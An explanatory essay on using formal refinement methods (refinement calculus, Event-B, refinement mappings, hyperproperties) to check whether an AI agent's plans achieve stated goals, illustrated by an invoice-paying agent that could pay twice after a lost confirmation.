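# Can formal refinement methods verify that an agent's plans achieve its stated goals?

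## Goals, specifications, plans and proofs

Formal refinement is a family of software engineering methods for turning an abstract description of what a program must do into a detailed one that a computer can run. The developer writes a series of descriptions and proves that each new one allows no behaviour that the previous one ruled out. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on somebody's behalf. Many agents now run on large language models, which can write a plan in seconds and then act on it by calling other software. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so it would be useful to know before the agent acts whether its plan brings about the outcome the user asked for.

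### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an agent this instruction: every approved invoice must be paid exactly once within 30 days. The *goal* is the outcome in the world that the company wants, and it exists before anyone writes a formula. Suppliers should have the money the company owes them, on time and not twice. A *specification* is a formal statement of what a system or plan must do, precise enough to prove things against. One candidate is:

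For every invoice *i* approved at time *t*, there is exactly one payment *p* of *i*, and *t* ≤ time(*p*) ≤ *t* + 30 days.

Writing that line requires choices that the instruction left open. The clock could start at approval, as it does here, or on the invoice date. A payment could be the order sent to the bank or the arrival of the money in the supplier's account. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives "payment" as an example of a word whose meaning varies between speakers, and even for one speaker at different times. His remedy is the designation, an informal rule for each basic formal term that tells a person how to recognise what it refers to in the world. He illustrates the danger of omitting designations with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut while it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the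 electromagnet that moved the valve, and nobody had specified what "shut" referred to. An agent that treats a bank's confirmation number as a payment could make the same mistake.

A *plan* consists of the actions an agent commits to, possibly with branches, loops and sub-plans. A simple one for the invoice agent is a daily loop: fetch the approved invoices, skip those already on a list of paid ones, pay the rest and add them to the list. To reason about a plan, one needs to know what each action does, and a *contract* supplies this as a precondition that the action requires and a postcondition that it guarantees. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, describe a system that checks the plans of language-model agents before they run, and their first example of a contract happens to be a payment tool. It requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and it guarantees that a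 confirmation ID comes back. (It does not guarantee that anyone has received money.)

Soteria's plans are graphs whose nodes are stages of the work and whose edges are mostly tool calls. A guard, which is a true-or-false condition on the data gathered so far, determines which edge the agent may take. One example plan looks up an airline reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The airline's policy also requires the agent to check first that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The plan omits this step, so the checker rejects it before the agent calls any tools. Contracts alone are poorly suited to catching this fault because each contract constrains one call, while the rule is about the order of calls.

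An *invariant* is a condition that holds in every reachable state, and it is the natural way to prove that the invoice agent never pays an invoice twice. Suppose the action Pay(*i*) can run only if invoice *i* is approved and not on the paid list, and that it sends one transfer for *i* and adds *i* to the list in a single step. The invariant is that every invoice on the list has exactly one transfer and every other invoice has none. It holds at the start, when the list is empty and no money has moved. If it holds just before Pay(*i*), then *i* has no transfer yet. Pay(*i*) gives *i* one transfer, puts it on the list and changes nothing for the other invoices, so the invariant still holds afterwards. No other action moves money, so the invariant always holds, for any number of invoices in any order.

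The words "in a single step" matter because the connection could drop after the bank makes the transfer but before the agent updates its list. The paid invoice would then be missing from the list, and the agent would pay it again the next morning.

### Safety and liveness

Paying twice violates a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens, while never paying violates a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens. "Safety" has only this technical meaning here and does not mean that nobody comes to harm.

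Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A property *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to an execution in *P*. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to an execution in *P*. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

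The split between safety and liveness matters because proving safety requires an invariant, while proving liveness requires a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. If the agent processes invoices in queue order and never stops working, that quantity could be the number of invoices ahead of a given one.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes safety from liveness by whether a finite observation can show that the property has failed, which is always possible for safety and never for liveness. If the property is that no invoice is paid twice, a second transfer for the same invoice shows the failure on the day it happens. If the property is that the invoice is eventually paid, no day's records can show a failure, since the payment might still come tomorrow.

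The 30-day limit complicates this, because once day 30 has passed without a payment, the failure is final. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response within a fixed time "has many characteristics of safety". The whole invoice specification is therefore close to a pure safety property, provided the clock keeps moving. Yet an agent that does nothing satisfies "never twice" and still misses the deadline. Jackson preserves this practical difference by classifying "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t" as liveness, even though it includes a deadline. He and colleagues draw a related distinction by requiring that a successful execution break none of the rules, which they call conformance, and produce the outcome the user intended.

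### What the agent controls

The agent can send an order to the bank, but it cannot make the bank carry the order out or control how much the company's treasurer leaves in the account. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made this limit part of the standard account of requirements in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave writes in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that the paper shows the environment is "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

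Their account has three parts. The requirement *R* is a condition on the world that the customer wants. The domain knowledge *K* describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does, and each statement in it is a *domain assumption*. The specification *S* describes the behaviour of the machine itself, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions drawn from the paper, adds that a programmer should be able to implement *S* directly. The relation between them is

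*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that *R* follows by logic from *K* and *S* together. Jackson, who writes *E* (for environment) where others write *K*, stresses that the deduction may use no further knowledge of the environment. If it turns out to need some, that knowledge has to go into *K* where people can look at it. The premises must also be consistent with one another, as van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, points out; from contradictory premises one can prove anything. Zave and Jackson reserve the word "specification" for *S*. Since *R* can be a formal statement too, it helps to call *R* the formal goal and *S* the machine specification.

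Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, apply the idea to a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments. The software cannot detect an entry or make anybody insert a coin. It can only send two signals, lock and unlock. The derivation therefore relies on facts about the turnstile: visitors must push the barrier to enter, they cannot push it while it is locked, and hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. From these facts, Jackson and Zave derive a rule the software can follow. When the turnstile is unlocked and the visitors have used up all the coins, the software must lock it within 760 milliseconds unless another coin arrives first.

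The customer also wanted anyone who has paid to be able to enter. No machine can guarantee this in the strict sense, because a police cordon or the people ahead in the queue may stop the visitor. Jackson and Zave instead require only that the machine itself not prevent entry. That is a reasonable choice, but it is weaker than what the customer asked for, and somebody has to notice the change and accept it.

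For the invoices, let *R* be the formula given earlier, with "payment" meaning money in the supplier's account. Let *K* contain these assumptions:

- an approval shows up in the agent's records within 1 day;
- the account always holds enough money, and the bank accepts every well-formed order;
- the bank carries out each order exactly once, and the money arrives within 4 days;
- nobody else in the company pays these invoices.

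Let *S* require the agent to send exactly one well-formed order for each invoice its records show as approved, within 25 days of the approval appearing there, and to send no other orders. Then *R* follows. Each such invoice has one order and no other payer, so it is paid exactly once, within 1 + 25 + 4 = 30 days.

If a public holiday stretches the bank's 4 days to 5 and the agent sends an order on the last day allowed, the supplier gets the money on day 31. *S* holds but *R* fails, even though the derivation is valid, because an assumption in *K* was false. A stricter *S* would allow for this delay. If the agent had to send its orders within 20 days, the bank could take 9 and *R* would still hold. But no version of *S* can ensure *R* if the account is empty.

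Van Lamsweerde separates assumptions that prescribe what people or devices will do, which he calls expectations, from descriptive assumptions that may not always hold, which he calls domain hypotheses. "Nobody else pays" is an expectation, and the company can enforce it by withdrawing other people's access to the account. "The account holds enough money" is closer to a hypothesis, and someone has to monitor the balance. His own example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so it releases the brake even when the driver doesn't want to move.

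Jackson and Zave loosely compare the step from *R* to *S* with program refinement. Program refinement turns a specification into executable code through steps that rely on the properties of the computer, whereas the step from *R* to *S* relies on the properties of the environment, which are much harder to be sure of.

### Verification and validation

Verification establishes whether a plan meets its specification, while validation establishes whether the specification is the right one. NASA says that verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done". The terms have not always been used this way. Course slides from UC Irvine quote Barry Boehm's 1984 definition, under which validation compares the finished software with the software requirements. Read literally, that definition doesn't cover finding out that the requirements are wrong.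 NASA's software engineering handbook does, because it extends validation to the requirements themselves.

The invoice agent can pass verification and fail validation even when all its assumptions are true. For example, a supplier who hears nothing for three weeks might send the bill again under a new number, and a manager might approve both. The agent then pays each invoice exactly once, as the formula requires, but the company has paid the same debt twice. Replacing "invoice" with "debt" in the formula is the obvious repair, but it requires a rule for recognising when two invoices stand for the same debt. A rule that matches supplier and amount would treat two separate deliveries of the same goods at the same price as one debt. Jackson holds that such rules are never perfect, and that a claim that a system satisfies its requirements can be no more accurate than the rules connecting its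 terms to the world.

### How machines check proofs

A proof assistant is a program in which a person, or now often a language model, writes a proof in a formal language, and a small core of trusted code checks every step. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best known. The author can use any mathematics the system supports, including induction over an unlimited number of invoices. The author has to supply the ideas, although the assistant can fill in routine steps. Unless the core has a bug, it rejects any mistake in the argument, but it can still accept a proof that relies on a badly chosen definition.

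An automated prover searches for a proof on its own. The user gives it a formula, and it returns a proof, a counterexample or, often, no answer before time runs out. Soteria uses this approach through a verifier called Dafny. For each point in a plan, Soteria collects what is known about the plan's variables, and Dafny must then prove that these facts and the guard together imply the precondition of the next tool call. Such a formula is a *proof obligation*, which a person or program must prove before the plan counts as correct. Other obligations rule out dead ends by requiring at least one guard to be true wherever the plan branches. In the airline example, the branches are "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours", which cover every case.

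A model checker explores the states of a model, usually a finite one, and reports either that a property holds in all of them or a sequence of steps that violates it. For the invoice agent, the model might include three invoices and a bank whose confirmations sometimes get lost. The checker would soon find a sequence in which the agent sends an order, the bank pays, the confirmation is lost, and the agent sends the order again, so the bank pays twice. Finding this sequence takes no ingenuity from the user, but the number of states grows very fast with the size of the model. If the checker finds no violation with three invoices, that result doesn't extend to more invoices unless someone argues separately that adding them makes no difference.

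Testing, by contrast, means running the plan on chosen cases and observing what happens. If the confirmation for each of 20 invoices may arrive or get lost, there are 2^20 possible patterns, a little over a million, and a thousand test runs cover at most a tenth of one per cent of them. The invariant argument covers every pattern for any number of invoices, as long as each payment and its entry in the list really do happen together. But a test against the real bank includes details, such as holidays, that may be missing from the written description a proof relies on.

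### Three questions in one

Whether formal methods can verify that an agent's plans achieve its stated goals is three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

*Does the plan meet the formal goal?* Once the assumptions are granted this is mathematics, and a machine can check the answer.

Whether the assumptions are true depends on the bank, the account and the rest of the staff, and the answer can change the day after someone finishes the proof.

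What the person meant is not written as a formula, so the formal goal can't be formally compared with it. Somebody at the company has to read the specification, think of the supplier who sends the same bill twice, and decide whether "every approved invoice" was what they wanted.

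## What a refinement proof establishes

A refinement proof can show that a plan meets its formal goal, but the strength of that result depends on how the theory defines behaviour. Some versions consider only a program's final state, while others consider each step or whole infinite executions. Refinement preserves the goal "never pays twice" in all of these versions, but in some it may not preserve "eventually pays" or "does not give away a secret".

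### The refinement calculus

The refinement calculus builds on Edsger Dijkstra's idea of the weakest precondition. For a program *P* and a condition *R*, wp(*P*, *R*) describes the starting states from which *P* is certain to stop with *R* true. If *P* adds 1 to *x* and *R* is *x* > 10, then wp(*P*, *R*) is *x* > 9. A program *Q* refines *P*, in symbols *P* ⊑ *Q*, if

for every condition *R*, wp(*P*, *R*) ⇒ wp(*Q*, *R*).

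If a program *Q* refines a program *P*, then *Q* guarantees every result that *P* guarantees. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) gives an example in which *P* may halve a number if it is divisible by 2 and may divide it by 3 if it is divisible by 3. Starting from 6, *P* can return 3 or 2. Starting from 7, it guarantees nothing, not even that it will stop. *Q* halves even numbers and divides all others by 3, dropping the remainder. *Q* refines *P* because from 6 it returns 3, which *P* allows, and from 7 it returns 2, where *P* guarantees nothing.

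Morgan's notation also allows pieces of a program that nobody has written yet. The specification statement

*w* : [*pre*, *post*]

stands for any program that, started with *pre* true, changes only the variables in *w* and stops with *post* true. Two basic rules follow from the definition of refinement:

- *Weaken the precondition*: if *pre* ⇒ *pre′*, then *w* : [*pre*, *post*] ⊑ *w* : [*pre′*, *post*].
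- *Strengthen the postcondition*: if *post′* ⇒ *post*, then *w* : [*pre*, *post*] ⊑ *w* : [*pre*, *post′*].

The University of Southampton's *Refinement Laws* lists 19 laws, including versions of the rules for weakening a precondition (requiring less beforehand) and strengthening a postcondition (guaranteeing more afterward). Others introduce assignments, branches and loops. Suppose a plan for paying a supplier contains a step that requires 1,000 euros in the account and guarantees that the supplier has the money within 30 days. A routine that needs only 400 euros and delivers the money within 10 days refines this step. A routine that needs 2,000 euros does not, however fast it is.

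A specification can be strengthened until no program can satisfy it. The statement [true, false] must stop in a state where a contradiction holds, and by the definition it refines every program. Morgan calls such statements miracles, since no computer can execute them, and shows how one can appear by accident. A developer who wants *x* = 0 decides that the last step will copy *y* into *x*. The remaining step must make *y* equal to 0 but may change only *x*, which is impossible unless *y* was already 0. Every refinement step was valid, but the plan cannot be completed. A separate check excludes this by requiring that whenever *pre* holds, some values of the variables in *w* satisfy *post*.

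Morgan and colleagues credit Ralph-Johan Back with first adding specifications to Dijkstra's language. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) treats both programs and specifications as contracts between agents. In this framework, a program is correct if it refines its specification, so correctness is a special case of refinement. Meyer and Weber (2025) reconstruct the theory from elementary set theory, with machine-checked proofs, and define correctness and refinement using only the subset relation.

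### Simulation and gluing invariants

An abstract description and a detailed one usually have different variables. The abstract invoice agent needs only a set of paid invoices, while the detailed one has messages, replies and timers. To compare them, the developer supplies a gluing invariant *J*(*v*, *w*), which says when an abstract state *v* and a detailed state *w* match. *J* is a *forward simulation* if two things hold:

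- every initial detailed state matches some initial abstract state;
- if *J*(*v*, *w*) holds and the detailed description can step from *w* to *w′*, then there is a *v′* with *J*(*v′*, *w′*) such that the abstract description can step from *v* to *v′*, or *v′* = *v*.

A refinement proof establishes that any run of the detailed description can be replayed step by step on the abstract one, with the two matching throughout. The abstract state may stay the same when a detailed step changes only details that the abstract description leaves out.

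Event-B, a descendant of the B method that railway engineers use, splits a refinement proof into separate proof obligations. An Event-B model, called a machine, consists of variables, an invariant *I*(*v*) and a set of events. Each event has a guard, which is the condition under which it may occur, and an action that changes the variables in one indivisible step. In the table below, which follows *Rodin* (Abrial, Butler and colleagues, 2009), the abstract event has guard *P*(*v*) and sets *v* to *E*(*v*). The detailed event that refines it has guard *Q*(*w*) and sets *w* to *F*(*w*). A new event, which has no abstract counterpart, has guard *R*(*w*) and sets *w* to *G*(*w*).

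| Obligation | Assume | Prove | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | *I*(*v*), *P*(*v*) | *I*(*E*(*v*)) | The event keeps the invariant true |
| Guard strengthening | *I*(*v*), *J*(*v*, *w*), *Q*(*w*) | *P*(*v*) | The detailed event occurs only where the abstract one could |
| Simulation | *I*(*v*), *J*(*v*, *w*), *Q*(*w*) | *J*(*E*(*v*), *F*(*w*)) | After both events the states still match |
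| New event | *I*(*v*), *J*(*v*, *w*), *R*(*w*) | *J*(*v*, *G*(*w*)) | The new event changes nothing that the abstract description shows |
| Termination | *I*(*v*), *J*(*v*, *w*), *R*(*w*) | *V*(*w*) ∈ ℕ and *V*(*G*(*w*)) < *V*(*w*) | New events cannot go on forever by themselves |

*V* in the last row is the variant, a natural number that each new event must decrease. Events that allow several results carry a further obligation, feasibility, which rules out miracles by requiring at least one result to exist whenever the guard is true.

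A failed proof obligation often shows what is missing from a model. Abrial and colleagues model a system that records who is inside a building, using two sets, *in* and *out*, that must not overlap. Their first version of the event Enter adds a person to *in* but forgets to remove them from *out*. The tool must then prove that the sets still don't overlap after someone in *out* enters. They do overlap, so the proof fails, and the failed obligation points to the missing line. Later they replace the two sets with a single status for each person. The tool cannot show that someone with status OUT belongs to the set *out*, because nothing in the model connects the two. They add that implication as a gluing invariant, and the proof succeeds.

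### A retry that pays twice

Let *A* be a fixed set of approved invoices. The abstract description has one variable, the set *paid*, which starts empty, and one event:

- Pay(*i*): when *i* ∈ *A* and *i* ∉ *paid*, add *i* to *paid*.

In the detailed version the agent sends the bank an order over a network that sometimes loses messages, and it tries again if no reply arrives before a timeout. The number *n*(*i*) counts the transfers that the bank has made for invoice *i*. The set *sent* holds the invoices for which the agent has sent at least one order, and *confirmed* holds those for which it has received a reply. At the start *n*(*i*) is 0 for every invoice and both sets are empty. There are four events:

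- First(*i*), a first order that reaches the bank: when *i* ∈ *A* and *i* ∉ *sent*, add *i* to *sent* and increase *n*(*i*) by 1.
- Retry(*i*), a repeated order that reaches the bank: when *i* ∈ *sent* and *i* ∉ *confirmed*, increase *n*(*i*) by 1.
- Lost(*i*), an order that goes missing on the way: when *i* ∈ *A* and *i* ∉ *confirmed*, add *i* to *sent*.
- Reply(*i*), a reply that arrives: when *n*(*i*) ≥ 1 and *i* ∉ *confirmed*, add *i* to *confirmed*.

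First and Retry should refine Pay, since they move money. Lost and Reply are new events. The gluing invariant *J* is that, for every *i* in *A*,

*n*(*i*) = 1 if *i* ∈ *paid*, and *n*(*i*) = 0 otherwise.

The proof also needs a small invariant about the detailed machine alone: if *i* ∉ *sent*, then *n*(*i*) = 0.

The guard of First(*i*) gives *i* ∉ *sent*, so *n*(*i*) = 0. By *J*, the invoice is therefore not in *paid*, as the guard of Pay(*i*) requires. After First(*i*), *i* is in *paid* and *n*(*i*) is 1, so *J* still holds. Lost and Reply change neither *paid* nor *n*.

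For Retry(*i*), the guard-strengthening obligation is:

*Assume* *J*, *i* ∈ *sent* and *i* ∉ *confirmed*. *Prove* *i* ∉ *paid*.

By *J*, this amounts to proving *n*(*i*) = 0, and nobody can prove it, because the assumptions also hold when *n*(*i*) = 1. The agent has no reply, but the absence of a reply doesn't imply the absence of a transfer. This is the lost confirmation again, and for an invoice of 400 euros two steps are enough to pay twice:

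| What happens | *n*(*i*) | Could Pay(*i*) occur at this point? | Total sent to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First(*i*) reaches the bank, but the reply gets lost | 1 | yes | 400 euros |
| Retry(*i*) reaches the bank after the timeout | 2 | no, *i* is already in *paid* | 800 euros |

Adding the missing implication as an invariant does not work here as it did for the building. The new invariant would be that if *i* is in *sent* but not in *confirmed*, then *n*(*i*) = 0. This makes Retry's guard obligation provable, but First cannot preserve the invariant, because right after First(*i*) the bank has made one transfer and no reply has arrived. Declaring Retry a new event doesn't help either, because a new event must leave *J* true while *paid* stays the same, and Retry increases *n*(*i*).

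The developer can, however, make the obligations for guards and simulation provable without changing what the agent does, by weakening *J* so that *n*(*i*) is *at least* 1 when *i* is in *paid*. The developer splits Retry in two. A retry for an invoice without a transfer refines Pay, and a retry for any other invoice is a new event, which the weaker *J* permits. The supplier still receives 800 euros, but *paid* now means "paid at least once". A gluing invariant relates the terms of the abstract description to the detailed state, so anyone who relies on the proof has to read the invariant as carefully as the specification.

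### The repair adds an assumption about the bank

The usual repair is to give each invoice *i* a unique payment key *k*(*i*), which the agent attaches to every order for that invoice. The bank keeps a list *seen* of the keys it has processed. When an order arrives with a new key, the bank makes the transfer and adds the key to *seen* in the same step. If the key is already in *seen*, the bank repeats its confirmation without making another transfer.

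Retry therefore becomes two events. One has the extra guard *k*(*i*) ∉ *seen* and refines Pay; the other has the extra guard *k*(*i*) ∈ *seen* and is new. The proof uses the original *J* and one more invariant, that for every *i* in *A*

*k*(*i*) ∈ *seen* exactly when *n*(*i*) = 1.

Suppose an order arrives with *k*(*i*) ∉ *seen*. The new invariant rules out *n*(*i*) = 1, and *J* says *n*(*i*) is 0 or 1, so *n*(*i*) is 0 and *i* is not in *paid*. The obligation that failed before now holds. After the transfer, *n*(*i*) is 1, *k*(*i*) is in *seen* and *i* is in *paid*, so both invariants hold for *i*. They also hold for every other invoice *j* because *k*(*j*) differs from *k*(*i*). If two invoices shared a key, the bank would treat the order for one as a repeat of the other, and one supplier would never get any money. When *k*(*i*) ∈ *seen*, no money moves, so there is nothing to check.

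The proof depends on the guard *k*(*i*) ∉ *seen*, which the agent can't evaluate because the list is on the bank's computers. The two new events describe what the bank does, so they belong to *K*, the domain knowledge, and not to the agent's specification. They assume that the bank keeps each key for as long as the agent might retry, and that it checks the key and makes the transfer as one step even when two orders arrive together. If the bank deletes keys after 24 hours and the agent retries after a two-day network failure, the supplier gets 800 euros again, even though every step of the proof is still valid.

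The agent must also reuse the key when it retries a payment. If it generates a random key for each attempt, the bank treats the attempts as unrelated orders and pays each one. Computing the key from the invoice number prevents this, even if the agent crashes and loses its record of what it sent.

### Refinement mappings

In the invoice example the detailed state determines the abstract one completely: *paid* is the set of invoices with *n*(*i*) = 1. Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 1988 and in a journal in 1991, study this case in general. Their specifications consist of a state machine and a supplementary property *L*, which usually expresses liveness. Part of each state is visible from outside and the rest is internal. A specification *S*₁ implements *S*₂ if every visible behaviour that *S*₁ allows is one that *S*₂ allows.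 A refinement mapping is a function *f* from the states of *S*₁ to the states of *S*₂ that satisfies four conditions:

- R1: *f* leaves the visible part of the state unchanged.
- R2: *f* takes initial states to initial states.
- R3: if *S*₁ can step from *s* to *t*, then *S*₂ can step from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*t*), or *f*(*s*) = *f*(*t*).
- R4: *f* turns every complete behaviour of *S*₁ into one that satisfies *S*₂'s property *L*.

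Abadi and Lamport prove that if such a mapping exists, *S*₁ implements *S*₂. A verifier can check the first three conditions one state or one step at a time. R4 concerns whole infinite behaviours and ensures that *S*₁ meets the liveness requirements of *S*₂. If both descriptions make the bank transfers visible, R1 also rules out the trick with the weakened gluing invariant, because the abstract description would have to show the second transfer too.

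An implementation can be correct without having a refinement mapping. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a system that displays ten arbitrary values in sequence. The abstract version picks all ten before showing any, and the detailed version picks each one when it is due. Viewers see the same displays, but no function can compute the abstract state from the detailed state, because the detailed state doesn't yet contain the later values. The remedy is to add a *prophecy variable*, which holds predictions of future choices without affecting the system's behaviour. A *history variable* records past ones.

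Their main theorem is that these two kinds of variable are always enough, under three conditions. The liveness part of *S*₁ must not forbid any finite run that its state machine allows. Any finite piece of visible behaviour of *S*₂ must fit only finitely many internal histories. And when *S*₂ forbids a behaviour, the visible part and a finite portion of the whole must be enough to show that it is forbidden. So a developer who cannot find a mapping hasn't shown that the plan is wrong. For the invoice agent without keys, the two-step run that ends in a double payment shows that it is.

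### Why the proofs compose

Refinement is transitive because implication is transitive: if *P* ⊑ *Q* and *Q* ⊑ *T*, then *P* ⊑ *T*. A developer can therefore go from goal to program in many small steps, comparing each description only with the one before it. If the next step replaces the set *sent* with a database table, the developer only has to prove how the table relates to the set and doesn't have to repeat the argument about double payment.

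Proofs also compose across the parts of a single plan. Morgan and colleagues state the theorem that if *P* ⊑ *Q*, then replacing *P* with *Q* inside a larger program built from sequences, branches and loops refines the larger program. A companion theorem establishes that *w* : [*pre*, *post*] ⊑ *P* exactly when *P*, started with *pre* true, stops with *post* true and changes nothing outside *w*. Together, the theorems allow a proof to use a sub-plan's contract without referring to its steps.

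Suppose a month-end plan calculates a tax reserve, settles invoice *i*, and then reports the reserve to the manager. For the middle step the developer writes

*n*(*i*) : [*i* ∈ *A* and *n*(*i*) = 0, *n*(*i*) = 1]

and proves the month-end plan correct on that basis. Any payment routine that meets the contract can take this place later, and if the company changes banks, only the routine needs a new proof. Soteria relies on the same principle for tool calls, and goal trees apply it to subgoals.

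The *n*(*i*) before the colon means that the routine may change nothing else the plan keeps track of. A routine that took the money for the invoice from the tax reserve would satisfy the postcondition but make the manager's report false. When an agent's tools can send email or delete files, a sub-plan must leave many things alone, and the proof covers only those that somebody thought to include as variables.

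The contract also assumes that no other agent interferes. If a second agent pays the same invoices, *n*(*i*) = 0 may be true when the routine starts but false by the time it acts. Theories of refinement for concurrent programs therefore add two conditions to each contract, one limiting what others may do while the component runs and one limiting what the component may do to them.

### What carries down to the plan

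The literature appears to disagree about which properties refinement preserves. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) write that refinement preserves every trace property, meaning a property that each execution satisfies or violates on its own. A system is a set *T* of executions, and it has property *P* if *T* ⊆ *P*. A refinement is a subset *T′* of *T*, so *T′* ⊆ *P*. This argument covers liveness as well as safety. But in *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement*, Steve Schneider, Treharne and colleagues (2014) say that refinement in Event-B preserves safety and that liveness requires additional reasoning.

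Both are right, because they mean different things by refinement. The subset argument compares complete executions. Event-B's guard and simulation obligations compare single steps, so they match every finite piece of a detailed run with a piece of an abstract run. That is enough for safety, since any violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps. But it doesn't rule out a detailed run that stalls where the abstract description would have continued.

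Even a safety property carries over to the refinement only if it concerns things the abstract description mentions. Schneider and colleagues use a lift whose abstract version has no doors. "The doors never close" is true of the abstract lift but false of the refined one, which has doors. For the invoice agent, suppose someone adds an event that emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger. The event changes neither *paid* nor *n*(*i*), so it satisfies the new-event obligation. To rule it out, the company has to include outgoing email in the specification.

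#### Liveness

The smallest counterexample for liveness is again the agent that does nothing. If every guard in the detailed invoice machine is "false", each obligation about guards and simulation has a false assumption and is trivially true, but no invoice ever gets paid.

The lift is a less artificial example. In the abstract version, whenever the lift goes to the top, it eventually returns to the ground. The refined version can move only with its doors closed. After reaching the top, it may open and close its doors forever, or stop permanently with them open. To rule out the endless opening and closing, the proof needs a variant. To rule out the permanent stop, it must also establish deadlock freedom, meaning that at least one event is always possible.

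Without a further assumption about the network, we cannot prove that the invoice agent with payment keys both stops and pays the invoice. If it retries without limit, Lost(*i*) can occur repeatedly without changing anything, so no variant decreases. If it gives up after five attempts, the number of attempts left helps to form a variant and the termination proof succeeds, but the agent stops with the invoice unpaid when the network loses all five orders. One assumption that would rule this out is that at least one in any five orders for an invoice reaches the bank. The refinement calculus also needs an assumption about the network. Its contracts require a program to stop, so a loop that might retry forever does not meet the contract for settling an invoice without one.

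Schneider and colleagues prove that, in a chain of refinements where every new event eventually gets a variant, any infinite run with infinitely many new events also has infinitely many of the original ones. In their vending machine example, customers could at first insert coins forever without choosing anything. The last refinement ties payments to the limited stock, which provides a decreasing quantity.

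This still doesn't guarantee that any particular event occurs. If new invoices keep coming in, an agent could pay one every hour for years and never get to the one at the bottom of the pile. Ruling this out requires a *fairness* assumption. Under the common one, weak fairness, an event that remains possible from some point on must eventually happen. Refinement may not preserve fairness, because a detailed event can have a stronger guard that keeps switching between true and false. *Proof obligations for specification and refinement of liveness properties under weak fairness* adds two obligations to carry liveness from the abstract model to the refined one.

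#### Confidentiality

Ordinary refinement can turn a specification that protects a secret into a plan that reveals it. Suppose the company has privately decided which suppliers to drop next year. The specification allows payment on any day from 1 to 30, whatever the company has decided. A detailed plan pays the suppliers it will keep on day 5 and those it will drop on day 30. This is a valid refinement because every payment arrives once and on time, but a supplier who knows the pattern can infer the decision from the payment date.

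Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, but one refinement always outputs the secret. The subset argument fails because secrecy isn't a property of single executions. Whether "paid on day 30" reveals anything depends on what else could have happened. They call a property of the whole set of executions a *hyperproperty*, and show that refinement by subset works for exactly those hyperproperties that, when true of a set of executions, are also true of all its subsets. A limit on mean response time over all executions doesn't meet this condition. If a system has one execution that takes 1 day and another that takes 29, the mean is 15 days, and a refinement that drops the fast one raises it to 29.

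One remedy is to restrict refinement itself, as Morgan (2006) does in *The Shadow Knows*. He adds to the state a "shadow", the set of values that a hidden variable could still have as far as an observer can tell. Choosing a visible value freely leaves the shadow unchanged, but copying the secret into the visible variable shrinks it to a single value, so the new relation doesn't count replacing the choice with the copy as a refinement. Overwriting the visible variable afterwards doesn't restore the shadow, because the observer has already seen the secret. Morgan shows that the relation still allows useful refinements by deriving a known protocol in which a group learns whether one of its members paid for dinner without learning who. Restricting refinement this way makes composition harder. Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann, in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional – Sometimes*,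 investigate when refinement that preserves confidentiality composes in a setting with probabilities.

The other remedy is to choose a stronger secrecy policy that survives refinement. One such policy requires that two runs with the same public inputs always look the same from outside. A developer can check this by proving that two copies of the system with the same invoices but different secrets pay on the same dates. The original specification fails this test because it allows any date. If the company first refines it to "pay on day 10", it passes, and so does every later refinement. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend this two-copy method to a larger class of policies.

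#### Time and probability

Step-by-step refinement has no built-in notion of duration. Abadi and Lamport deliberately treat two behaviours as the same if they differ only in how often a state repeats, so the number of steps can't measure time. To express the 30-day limit, a developer can add a variable for the date and an event Tick that moves it forward. But the ordinary rules allow a refinement to strengthen any guard, including Tick's. A plan that blocks Tick while an invoice is unpaid would satisfy the guard and simulation obligations and always meet its deadline. Theories of timed refinement have to rule this out, for instance by requiring that time can always advance. Every event that belongs to the outside world needs the same caution. A developer could strengthen the guard of Lost(*i*) to state that the network loses at most four orders in a row, and a proof checker would accept this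 whether or not the network behaves that way.

Probabilities raise a similar problem. The models above allow a message to arrive or get lost, but they don't specify how often each happens. If a specification says that the agent may or may not send an invoice to an auditor, an agent that never sends one still refines the specification. A company that wants a random half of its invoices sent would need a specification that states the probability and a refinement relation that preserves it. Abrial and colleagues left the syntax of Event-B open to such extensions, but the standard proof obligations don't cover them.

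## Proving that subgoals add up to the goal

Paying an invoice takes a manager, an agent and a bank, each doing a different part of the work. Someone has to decide which part belongs to the agent before anyone can prove that the agent's plan refines its specification. If the parts don't add up to the whole payment, each can have a valid proof and the supplier may still not be paid.

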